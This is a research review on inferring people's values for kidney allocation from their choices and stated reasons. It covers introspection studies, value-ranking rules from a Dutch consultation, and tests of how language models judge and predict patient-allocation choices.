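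The scale could produce the same pattern without any failure of self-knowledge. Suppose a respondent's choices give 85% of the weight to years gained and 5% to each of three other features. If she scores the three minor features at all, the most lopsided answer she can give is 3, 1, 1 and 1, which works out to 50% for years gained and about 17% for each of the others. She would look badly mistaken even if she knew exactly how she had decided. People who spread their weight across many features would run into this limit less often. A ranking has no such limit, and the ranks showed little difference between the groups.

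The written descriptions have a related problem, because the researchers recorded only whether a person mentioned a feature. Someone who wrote "mostly years gained, and occasionally dependents" would get equal shares for both. The kidney data therefore give some reason to think people overstate how many features they use, but do not show how accurate the reports are overall.

### Evidence from other kinds of choice

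Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether people's stated reasons are accurate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises the sceptical position, which Nisbett and Wilson set out in 1977. On this view, people have limited access to what causes their judgements, so they explain them with general theories about what should have mattered. Their explanations are accurate when the theory happens to be right, and wrong when the real influence is not obvious. The paper also cites work from 2005 by Johansson and others, who found that people can give reasons for choices they did not make.

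In a kidney survey, years gained is an obvious influence, so a respondent who mentions it may be right either because they know how they chose or because anyone could guess it. A patient's position on the screen is a less obvious influence, and hardly anyone would give it as a reason. Researchers can address it through survey design, for instance by randomising which patient appears on the left, as Keswani and colleagues did with their repeated cases. For the features in the table, a sceptic would want evidence that people know more about their own choices than a stranger could guess.

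Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people's accounts of how they choose match their choices, though with homes and films instead of patients. In each of three studies, 300 people made 100 choices each between two options described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute, and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting one with that person's report.

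| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported the best-fitting procedure | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

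To test whether participants were merely applying general theories, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers saw the same choices and had much the same common knowledge about homes and films, but their average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something that a careful observer could not work out. Morris and colleagues also argue that earlier research underestimated people's self-knowledge because it assumed that everyone decides by a full weighted sum, when only about 40% of their own participants did.

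People were less reliable about their procedure than about their weights. Only 35% to 47% of participants identified the right procedure, though guessing would have been right about one time in six. Some of the errors may come from the fitted models, since different procedures often lead to the same choices. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the kidney interviews, whose most distinctive findings are reports of procedure, such as P18's pruning and P4's ranking. P4's claim that years of life mattered most is easier to trust than the claim that dependents came in only when the years were close.

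The accuracy of people's reports ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as introspective did no better than others. A modeller therefore can't identify the accurate reports by asking people how introspective they are.

People can be expected to report their reasons less accurately for kidneys, for several reasons. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas participants in the kidney survey had to look back on some 300 choices made over about eight days. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a paper about whether language models can report their own decision weights, describes a correlation of about 0.80 as the highest that researchers have found in people, so the figures for homes are closer to the maximum than to the average. People also have a motive to misreport their reasons on moral questions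 that they don't have when choosing a film. Almost all the kidney interviewees volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. They were probably sincere, but none of the comparisons varied these characteristics, so their choices could not have contradicted what they said.

A mismatch can also arise because the researcher has measured the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues studied 1,396 people who first rated how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI assistant's answers, such as creativity and factual accuracy, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who said they prioritised a quality did not favour answers that had more of it according to the researchers' text-based measures, but they did favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Specific requests were more informative, as people who asked for shorter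 answers did give length less weight in their ratings.

This was a working paper about chatbots, but the same difficulty arises with patients. Suppose a respondent says that the kidney should go to whoever will take best care of it. A researcher has to decide which row of the table the respondent means. It might be drinking, obesity or even past crimes, and the respondent may have formed an impression from all of them together. If the researcher checks the statement against drinking alone, it may look false even though it fairly describes how the respondent saw the two patients.

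### Reasons as statements of what a person endorses

Someone who wants to build an allocation program might argue that it matters less than it seems whether reasons correctly identify what produced a choice. Suppose a respondent picks A in V1, and her answers across the survey imply a weight of −0.6 for each violent crime. When the researchers ask for her reasons, she says that a criminal record should never affect who gets a kidney, because the crimes are in the past and the justice system is biased. Several real interviewees took one or other of these positions. Her statement is false as an account of her choices, but she may still mean it, and she might be appalled to find a hospital's software using her −0.6.

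Some interviewees did not want a machine to copy everything they believed influenced their choices. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, although 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. Three of those 13 (P12, P14 and P16) were uneasy about features on which they believed they were biased, and hoped a computer would be more objective. One worry was about favouring patients with dependents because of one's own experience as a parent. P8 had nearly the opposite concern, that computers "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently.

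On this reading, it also matters less that interviewees confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues list this as a limitation because they wanted to know how people decide, but a committee writing allocation rules might be more interested in the recommendation.

Treating stated reasons as endorsements gives up one of the main arguments for collecting them, which is that they help predict judgements of new cases. For example, a respondent's explanation of why obesity counts was supposed to help predict how they would judge a patient whose obesity is genetic. It can do so only if the reason guides their judgements. If it expresses only what they endorse, it indicates how they think the case should be decided, which may differ from their answer when they see it. A modeller who follows the stated reason when the two conflict must treat some of the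 person's answers as mistakes and accept a lower score on any test of agreement with those answers.

Endorsement also needs its own evidence. If people can explain choices they never made, a fluent defence is weak evidence of a settled commitment, even when it isn't meant to explain what caused the choice. A better test would be to show the respondent in the example how often she had chosen against patients with convictions. She might be embarrassed and hold to her principle, or she might decide that violent crime matters to her after all. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who contradict themselves on repeated cases, though their survey did not do this.

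## Estimating values from choices and written reasons together

A modeller who has both choices and stated reasons from the same person needs a rule for combining them, especially when they conflict. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) proposes several such rules and tests them on a Dutch consultation about energy policy. The participants chose between policies, so the results are only indirect evidence about kidney allocation. But they also explained each choice in writing, which a kidney survey could ask people to do.

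The consultation took place in April and May 2020 in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could then write a reason for each option they had given points to. 876 participants wrote a total of 3,229 reasons.

Four annotators marked the words in these reasons that expressed values, and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept five of the most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge of the energy system), cooperation, and self-determination (residents making their own decisions). They wanted to work out each participant's *value ranking*, the five values in order of importance to that person.

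### Turning points into a value ranking

The points show which policies a person supports but not which values lie behind that support. Liscio and colleagues connect values to options with a *value-option matrix*, which has a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with the same matrix, in which a value counts as relevant to an option if the annotators found it at least 20 times in people's reasons for that option.

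For the choice-only ranking, each value's score is the sum of the points that the participant gave to the options with a 1 in that value's row. In matrix notation,

value scores = VO × C

where VO is the matrix and C is the column of points. The paper's example is someone who divides their points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20.

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large sites in a few places | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
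|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Points given* | *10* | *20* | *30* | *20* | *0* | *20* | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Nature and landscape gets 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70 points, missing only the 30 for the market. The resulting order is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership, and self-determination.

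The reason-only ranking orders values by how often a participant mentions them in their reasons, without using the points. If someone mentions leadership in two reasons and nature in one, leadership ranks first, nature ranks second, and the other three values tie for last.

### Correcting the ranking with reasons

The mildest way to combine choices and written reasons is to use the reasons only to break ties. For example, with points of 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If at least one of the participant's reasons mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, the rule ranks cooperation higher.

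The override rule goes further and changes the matrix. Suppose the participant in the table wrote only one reason, that becoming a major supplier of clean energy would be good for the environment. The choice-only ranking puts cost-effectiveness and cooperation above nature, although she mentioned neither. The rule treats these two values as irrelevant to the 20 points she gave that option, so it changes their 1s in that option's column to 0s. Cost-effectiveness drops from 100 to 80 and cooperation from 80 to 60. Nature keeps its 70 and moves up from third place to second.

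The paper's text and pseudocode differ on which values this rule applies to. In the text, it applies to higher-ranked values that none of the participant's reasons mention. The pseudocode omits that condition, so it would also remove a higher-ranked value that the participant had named in the same sentence as nature.

A third rule compares the reasons a person gives for different options. Suppose someone supports municipal control because they value leadership, and supports residents doing it themselves because they value self-determination. The shared matrix links both values to both options, so the first reason seems to rank leadership higher and the second seems to rank self-determination higher. The cross-option rule keeps each value only for the option where the person mentioned it. With the points in the table, leadership would fall to 40 and self-determination to 20, but their order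 would not change. There was probably no conflict to resolve here, because people can support different policies for different reasons.

The combined method applies the cross-option rule, then the override rule, then the tie-breaking rule, and none of them changes the points. When reasons and choices conflict, the method assumes that the shared matrix was wrong about what this person saw in the policy. Liscio and colleagues recognise other possible causes, such as mistakes in labelling the reasons and the gap between what people value and how they act. If a participant praises nature but gives her points to whatever will lower her own bills, the method still corrects her matrix.

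The rules can remove links between values and options but can't add them. In another of the paper's examples, a participant supports energy storage and gives cooperation as the reason. The override rule removes the link between storage and cost-effectiveness, but the shared matrix has no link between storage and cooperation, so cooperation gets none of the points for storage. An unusual reason can therefore lower other values' scores without raising the score of the value the person mentioned.

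### The premise that values appear in deliberation

The override rule always gives priority to the written reason. Liscio and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". In *The Afterlife* (2012), Scheffler describes valuing something as a combination of attitudes. A person who values a thing believes it is valuable, is prone to certain emotions about it, and experiences those emotions as deserved. She is also disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action when deliberating in relevant situations. Garthoff notes in a review of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition* that neither simply wanting a thing nor believing it is valuable is enough to count as valuing it.

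The method first appeared in a conference paper by Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022), which illustrates the premise with a user called Alice. If Alice values online privacy, she should bring it up when she and her friends discuss sharing sensitive pictures. She may still post a photo of her conference talk, because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if privacy never affects her deliberations, she probably does not value it.

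That is plausible, but the override rule depends on a much stronger claim. Scheffler describes a disposition that someone has across many situations. Under the rule, a value's absence from a sentence or two in a survey counts as evidence that it was irrelevant to the option. When Alice explains why she posted the photo, she will probably mention recognition and leave out privacy, even if privacy made her hesitate.

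The problem is worse for choices between patients. Suppose a respondent picks B in V1 and writes that three children depend on B. Her reason is good evidence that children matter to her, but it is hardly evidence that violent crime does not. She was explaining why she chose B, and B's two convictions counted against that choice. People are most likely to leave out the considerations that were outweighed, but a model must include them to predict whether she would still choose B if B had only one child. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking respondents for the strongest point in favour of the other patient.

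The premise also applies only when a choice results from deliberation. Liscio and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not aim to model individual moral decisions, which the psychologist Haidt argues come from intuition rather than reasoning. They want to make public participation more legitimate, so it makes sense for them to focus on what people are prepared to say in a debate. A respondent working through 60 pairs of kidney patients in one sitting probably decides many of them quickly, and may think of a reason only when asked for one.

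Even in the Dutch consultation, many people wrote very little. About 500 participants gave no reasons, so the rules cannot be applied to them. The annotators found the five values 2,098 times, or about 2.4 times for each person who wrote something. If someone's reasons mention two of the values, the other three are tied at the bottom of her reason-only ranking, but she may not be indifferent between them.

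### Agreement with human readers

To test the rankings, Liscio and colleagues recruited two evaluators who already knew about values and this consultation. The evaluators read a participant's points and reasons, then judged pairs of values taken from rankings on which the methods disagreed. For each pair, they could answer that one value mattered more to the participant, that both mattered equally, or that they did not know. They made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after the researchers dropped the "I do not know" answers.

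Both evaluators judged the same pair 269 times, and they agreed on 122 of these, or 45%. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.247. That implies that the evaluators would have agreed about 27% of the time by chance. The paper's main results use only the 122 comparisons on which they agreed. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives these percentages:

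| Method | Both evaluators, where they agreed | Matches out of 122 | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 71.3% | 87 | 63.0% | 50.9% |
| Reasons only | 68.9% | 84 | 60.0% | 50.5% |
| Override rule | 59.8% | 73 | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| Tie-breaking rule | 44.3% | 54 | 38.7% | 36.9% |
| Choices only | 27.0% | 33 | 23.0% | 29.4% |
| Cross-option rule | 22.1% | 27 | 21.3% | 27.6% |

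The combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the choice-only ranking did. Nearly all of that gain came from reading the reasons, because the reason-only ranking ignored the points and still matched the evaluators in only three fewer of the 122 comparisons than the combined method. The researchers had tried the rules in two orders and kept the one that matched the evaluators better, which may account for some of that difference. They say the small advantage needs confirming on other data.

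The ratio of 2.64 is not very stable. Measured against each evaluator's full set of answers, it is about 2.7 for the first evaluator and only 1.7 for the second. The conference version reported 3.31, with the same number of agreed comparisons. Its matrix had one extra link, between cooperation and large sites, although the annotators had found cooperation only 17 times in the reasons for that option, three short of the threshold. Removing that link may explain part of the drop, but other details of the calculation may have changed too.

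A more serious problem is that the evaluators had read the reasons. A participant who writes "the landscape must stay as it is" has practically named a value, whereas an evaluator who sees only the points has to guess which value a policy serves. Evaluators who had read the text would naturally rely on it, so their answers would resemble the reason-based rankings whether or not the reasons reflected what the participant cared about. The experiment is decent evidence that a simple rule can approximate an informed reader's interpretation, but it can't show that the interpretation is right. Liscio and colleagues think the best check would be to ask the participants.

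### A weak version of choice-only estimation

The choice-only ranking also did badly because of the shared matrix, in which the columns for the two most popular options contain only 1s. Participants gave these options just over half of their points on average, and each of those points raised all five values equally. If someone gave all 100 points to municipal leadership, their five values would tie. Yet in the reasons for that option, the annotators had found leadership 349 times and self-determination only 35 times.

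Parts of the order are fixed before anyone makes a choice. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so no other value can outrank it. Every option that counts towards self-determination also counts towards nature, so self-determination cannot outrank nature. Leadership cannot outrank cooperation for the same reason. Leaving ties aside, the choice-only method can produce only 5 of the 120 possible orders of five values, however a person divides the points.

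The results support this. The tie-breaking rule only affects ties, and it raised the number of matches from 33 to 54, so the choice-only ranking must have left at least 21 of the 122 pairs tied. A better choice-only method might weight each link by how often people mention the value in connection with that option, so that support for municipal control would count mainly towards leadership. That could close much of the gap without using anything the participant had written. The finding that reasons more than double the number of matches therefore applies to this particular matrix, and is little evidence of what choices could reveal with a better one.

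### Labelling reasons by computer

In that comparison, people had identified the values in every reason. A large consultation would need software for this, so Liscio and colleagues trained a classifier based on RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to predict which of the five values a reason mentions. Its F1 score was 0.64. F1 combines the share of the annotators' labels that a classifier finds with the share of its own labels that are correct, so 64% on both would give 0.64. Models trained on English translations scored 0.65, which suggests that working in Dutch was not the main difficulty. The researchers think the dataset was probably too small.

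To see how much the errors mattered, they compared rankings using the *Kemeny distance*. This distance adds 2 for each pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. Five values form ten pairs, so the maximum is 20. Using the classifier's labels instead of the annotators' changed the combined method's rankings by 1.88 on average, slightly less than one reversed pair. The standard deviation was 2.88, so some people's rankings must have changed much more than the average.

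Participants could correct such errors by checking the labels the software gave their reasons. Not everyone will have time to do this, so Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the people whose choice-only and reason-only rankings differed most. They tested this in a simulation that began with labels for 10% of the participants. In each of five rounds, they added labels for the 39 most inconsistent people and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they ran versions that instead added labels for 39 random people, or for the 145 reasons the classifier was least certain about.

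Choosing the most inconsistent people did not clearly help. All three versions came close to the classifier's best performance once they had labels for about 30% of the reasons, and the estimated rankings improved at about the same rate.

The distance measure may partly explain this result. If someone's reasons mention none of the five values, all five are tied in their reason-only ranking, which is a distance of 10 from any choice-only ranking without ties. The average distance between people's two rankings was 8.0, so this person would count as more inconsistent than average without having contradicted themselves. The researchers found that their strategy tended to pick people who had written few reasons, and labelling those reasons gives the classifier little to learn from.

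This simulation used existing annotations in place of participants' replies, and those replies could only correct labels. It did not test whether it helps to ask people about a real conflict between their reasons and their choices.

### What a version for patients would need

Every participant considers the same energy policies, so each policy can collect reasons from hundreds of people. In a kidney survey, almost every comparison involves new patients, so the matrix would have to link values to patient features instead of options. Weights inferred from each person's choices would replace the points.

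Suppose waiting time accounts for 30% of the total weight in a model of one respondent's choices. Waiting time can matter as a sign of urgency or as a place in a queue, so it would need a link to both values, and each would score 30. If the respondent writes that patients should get their turn, the tie-breaking rule ranks the queue above urgency. That ranking would help predict her judgement of a patient who joined the list last month but is getting worse quickly. Her survey choices could not reveal that judgement if no feature described how fast a patient was declining.

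The links would also need a direction, because drinking or a criminal record usually counts against a patient. Liscio and colleagues use labels only for the values that support an option, but they suggest adding labels for the values it harms. In V1, a respondent could then choose B and still record an objection to B's convictions.

A value ranking also isn't enough to choose between patients. Knowing that a respondent puts benefit before fairness does not settle whether two extra years of life outweigh five more years of waiting. A ranking may be enough for a municipality that wants an overview of what residents care about, but a version for choosing between patients should keep the inferred weights for prediction and use the reasons to work out why a feature matters and how the respondent might treat a feature the survey left out.

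Estimating values from choices and written reasons together would require case-by-case reasons from people who also made enough choices to fit a model. Neither of the 2025 kidney studies collected such data. A new survey could ask for a written reason after a random tenth of the comparisons, which would yield about 30 reasons per person over five sessions. Comparing these participants' judgements with those of a control group that gives no reasons would show whether giving reasons changes people's judgements. The researchers, or a language model, would have to label the reasons using a list of values drawn up for patients.

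Researchers could test the estimates by asking respondents to confirm or correct their own value rankings. But people may endorse a ranking that does not fit how they judge, so researchers should also test predictions on judgements that were not used to make the estimates. The most useful cases would be those where the reasons and the earlier choices lead to different predictions. If the reasons do not improve predictions there, they add little to a model of what the person will choose.

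### How much information a report can carry

Asking people directly what matters to them could also mean they have to answer far fewer questions. A choice between two patients gives at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight features can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 orders, so a full ranking can give up to log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits. It would take at least 16 choices between patients to give as much information.

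Both figures are upper limits. If researchers already know that a respondent ranks years gained first, her ranking can add at most 12.3 bits, from the order of the other seven features. A choice provides less than one bit when it is easy to predict.

A ranking also leaves out how much more one feature matters than another, so even a perfect ranking would need to be combined with some choices. If the invented penalty for each violent crime in V1 increases from 0.6 to 0.9, the order of the weights stays the same, but the probability of choosing A rises from 0.475 to 0.62 and the model's prediction changes from B to A.

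People can be wrong about what influenced them, so the rankings they report are often far from accurate. Suppose a respondent ranking eight features knows which three matter most to her, and in what order, but arranges the other five more or less at random. Only the first three places carry information about her, and there are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways to fill them, so her ranking provides at most 8.4 bits. A modeller who sees all eight places filled in cannot tell from the ranking alone which ones to ignore.

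Choices contain errors too. If a respondent picks the patient she does not favour 10% of the time, a choice that would otherwise provide one bit of information provides only about 0.53 bits. If these slips are independent, a model can average them out over more comparisons. This works less well for mistaken beliefs about oneself, which tend to persist. Someone who wrongly thinks that she ignores criminal records will probably report the same thing in every session, so asking her five times yields little more information than asking once.

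Trusting a respondent's reported ranking completely may produce worse predictions than never asking for it. The override rule carries this risk because it favours the written reason however many choices contradict it. It would be safer to treat the ranking as a first estimate of the weights and let the respondent's choices revise it. The modeller would give this estimate more initial influence if earlier respondents' reports had predicted their held-back judgements well. The estimate would probably help most in the first dozen or so comparisons, before the model had learned much from the choices.

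## Language models as readers of reasons and predictors of judgements

The models described above use features or values that researchers listed in advance. A *large language model*, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read a case or a reason written in ordinary sentences. Researchers can ask the model to judge cases without giving it any data from the people it is meant to represent. They can also train it further on those people's choices, with or without the reasons people wrote. Two studies of kidney allocation test language models, but neither gives them people's written reasons.

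### Judging patients without human data

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier surveys. The paper first circulated in 2025, and all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results describe an older generation of systems.

One test used 14 pairs of patients from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2021). Each patient had an age, a number of drinks per day and a number of child dependents. The patients differed on one feature in nine pairs and on two or three in the other five. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

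When only age or drinking differed, the models generally sided with the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually picked the patient with fewer dependents, but this depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When one patient had two dependents and the other had none, it chose the patient with dependents 35% of the time at the default temperature and 70% at temperature zero.

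In a second test, each model judged all 28 pairs of the eight profiles from the survey by Freedman and colleagues 30 times. Two of these profiles show how a model trades age against drinking. One is a 70-year-old who has one drink a month, and the other is a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day. Neither has other major health problems. The table shows the share of its comparisons that each profile won.

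| | Release date | Older light drinker | Younger heavy drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 68% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 72% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 60% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 61% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 58% | 60% |
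| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 47% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 47% | 72% |

Five models gave drinking more weight than age, though Gemma only barely. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker. The two DeepSeek models ranked every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old. Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro put all eight profiles in the same order as people did. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article about the study, quotes Hosseini as saying that chatbots "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits". That description fits several of the models, although the factor for the DeepSeek models was age.

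These priorities were also fragile. The models could normally see their earlier answers, just as a person taking a survey would remember theirs. When the researchers removed that history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Priorities that change for this reason are a poor estimate of what the public thinks.

A third set of cases, from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024), added features such as serious crimes, waiting time and years of life gained. Across their experiments, Dickerson and colleagues found that the models matched people's judgements fairly well on clear cases but diverged from them on cases where people disagreed with each other.

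The models' answers also varied far less than people's. In the 14-pair test, about 17% of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, between 0.2% and 6% of answers went against the model's own usual choice. This consistency would be fine in a model of one person with settled views, but it means that 60 answers from one model can't replace answers from 60 people.

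The models were also poor at predicting individuals' answers. Without seeing any of a person's earlier choices, eight of them predicted that person's answers correctly 54% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people often chose it, but the models rarely did. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 never chose it at temperature 0 or 2. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it almost every time at temperature 2, but they also produced a lot of gibberish at that setting, so those choices are poor evidence of moral hesitation.

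### When blame is the only difference

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, three of the same researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) later found what looks like the opposite. The twelve models they tested, mostly newer ones, usually chose at random between two patients when one had a history of unhealthy behaviour. They tested seven of the models both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

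| Developer | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (April 2026), GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026), GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026), Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (April 2026) |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout (April 2025), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) |

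The cases and the human answers came from *Should Responsibility Affect Who Gets a Kidney?* (Chan and colleagues, 2024). Patient B smoked, drank heavily, used drugs or ate badly, and patient A did not. In one set of cases, B had stopped or continued after the diagnosis, and respondents rated B's responsibility. In the other set, B had stopped in every case, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as A. For these cases, respondents chose A, B or a random decision before giving their ratings.

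| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *First set, ratings from 1 to 5* | | |
| B is responsible for the behaviour | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| B is responsible for the organ failure | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| *Second set, ratings from 1 to 7* | | |
| Deciding on the basis of B's behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| B is at fault for not getting the kidney | 4.84 | 2.90 |
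| *Second set, choices* | | |
| Decide randomly | 29% | 83% |

About 68% of people gave the kidney to patient A. Models in thinking mode did so 9% of the time, and models not in thinking mode did so 25% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models assess responsibility much as people do but don't base their allocations on it.

However, the models agreed most closely with people about responsibility in the first set of cases, while the allocation choices come from the second. In the second set, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.17 for people. Much of that difference arose because the researchers varied what B could have known. The models' average was 5.07 when B had known the risk and 2.08 when B had no easy way to find out, while people's ratings hardly changed. The best evidence for the gap is therefore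 the condition in which B knew the risk, because the models held B about as responsible as people did but gave the kidney to A in only about a quarter of trials.

A researcher who used these models in place of survey respondents would underestimate how often people favour the patient with the healthier past, and would expect people to excuse an uninformed patient much more than they do. The researcher would not have foreseen either error from the near-perfect agreement on responsibility for the behaviour in the first set of cases.

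A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it picked B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3% for people.

The preference for a random decision persisted through several changes to the questions, but its strength varied. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, the rate fell from 83% to 64%. In a test of five models, the rate was 79% for "decide randomly", 74% for "flip a coin" and 59% for "decline to choose". Thinking mode raised the rate from 82% to 88% across the seven models the researchers tested both ways, mainly because of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The other five favoured A in at most 5% of trials in either mode, so they had little room to change.

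Hosseini and colleagues argue that their finding is compatible with the earlier one. The patients in *Who Gets the Kidney?* differed in ways that many people consider legitimate grounds for a decision, such as age and dependents, whereas here the researchers had ruled out any medical effect of B's past. This explanation applies less clearly to several of the earlier pairs, which differed only in drinking and in which the models still favoured the lighter drinker. But those pairs left open the possibility that drinking would harm the new kidney, so a model could have treated drinking as medically relevant.

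One detail of the earlier study supports the explanation. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the conversation history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin flip in two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so in one. But Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, so some of the contrast may come from differences between model generations. Running the same models on both sets of cases would help separate these explanations.

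### Training on people's choices

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing language model further on examples of the task. Dickerson and colleagues had 40 choices from each of 132 people. They fine-tuned four models on each person's first 30 choices (3,960 in total) and tested them on the last 10. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. The models were Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), Gemma 3 in two sizes (March 2025) and Qwen3 14B (April 2025).

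| | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network | | 77% | | 67% |
| Decision tree | | 78% | | 64% |

Training improved all four language models. Before training, they gave drinking too little weight, unlike many of the nine models in the earlier comparison. Afterwards, they chose the lighter drinker more often, as people did. The best language model only matched a decision tree and a small neural network trained on the same choices. Being able to read English is no obvious advantage when each patient is described by three numbers.

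The fine-tuned models also learned to choose the coin flip, which none of them had done before. In more than 60% of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt described the patients but not the respondent. If one person flips the coin for a pair of patients and another picks one of them, a model with no information about the respondent must get one answer wrong.

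In another experiment, the researchers put 20 of a person's choices into the prompt and asked the model to answer 20 new cases as that person would. This method, called *few-shot prompting*, does not change the model itself. Of the eight models tested this way with two options, four improved and four got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, with accuracy rising from 58% to 64%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices correctly predicted 82% of the rest.

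The choices therefore contained plenty of information about each person, but the language models made little use of it. Newer models or a different prompt might do better. Still, adding written reasons would need to do more than raise a language model from 58% to 70%, because a simple model does better than that without them.

### Adding written reasons

The easiest way to use reasons is to put them in the prompt, so that each example contains the two patients, the person's choice and a sentence explaining it. If a respondent picks B in V1 and writes that the three children "would have nobody else", the model could use that reason to predict a different answer for a patient whose partner is healthy, even if the survey never mentioned partners.

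Reasons can also enter the training itself. Fine-tuning on choices adjusts a model to reduce

−log P(choice | case)

which is small when the model gives the person's actual choice a high probability. To include the reason, researchers can add a second term:

−log P(choice | case) − λ log P(reason | case, choice)

The model now has to predict both the person's choice and their explanation. The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. A written reason may contain 25 words, while the choice is a single letter, so a large λ would mostly train the model to imitate the respondent's prose. Alternatively, the model can learn to write the reason before making the choice, but a mistaken reason could then lead to a mistaken choice.

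Just and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, train chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers and add a term to the training objective for explanations of those preferences. They report that models learn from fewer examples this way. But a language model wrote the explanations after people had chosen, so the gain is not evidence that people's own reasons carry extra information. The explanations may simply point out differences between the two answers that a model would otherwise need more examples to learn.

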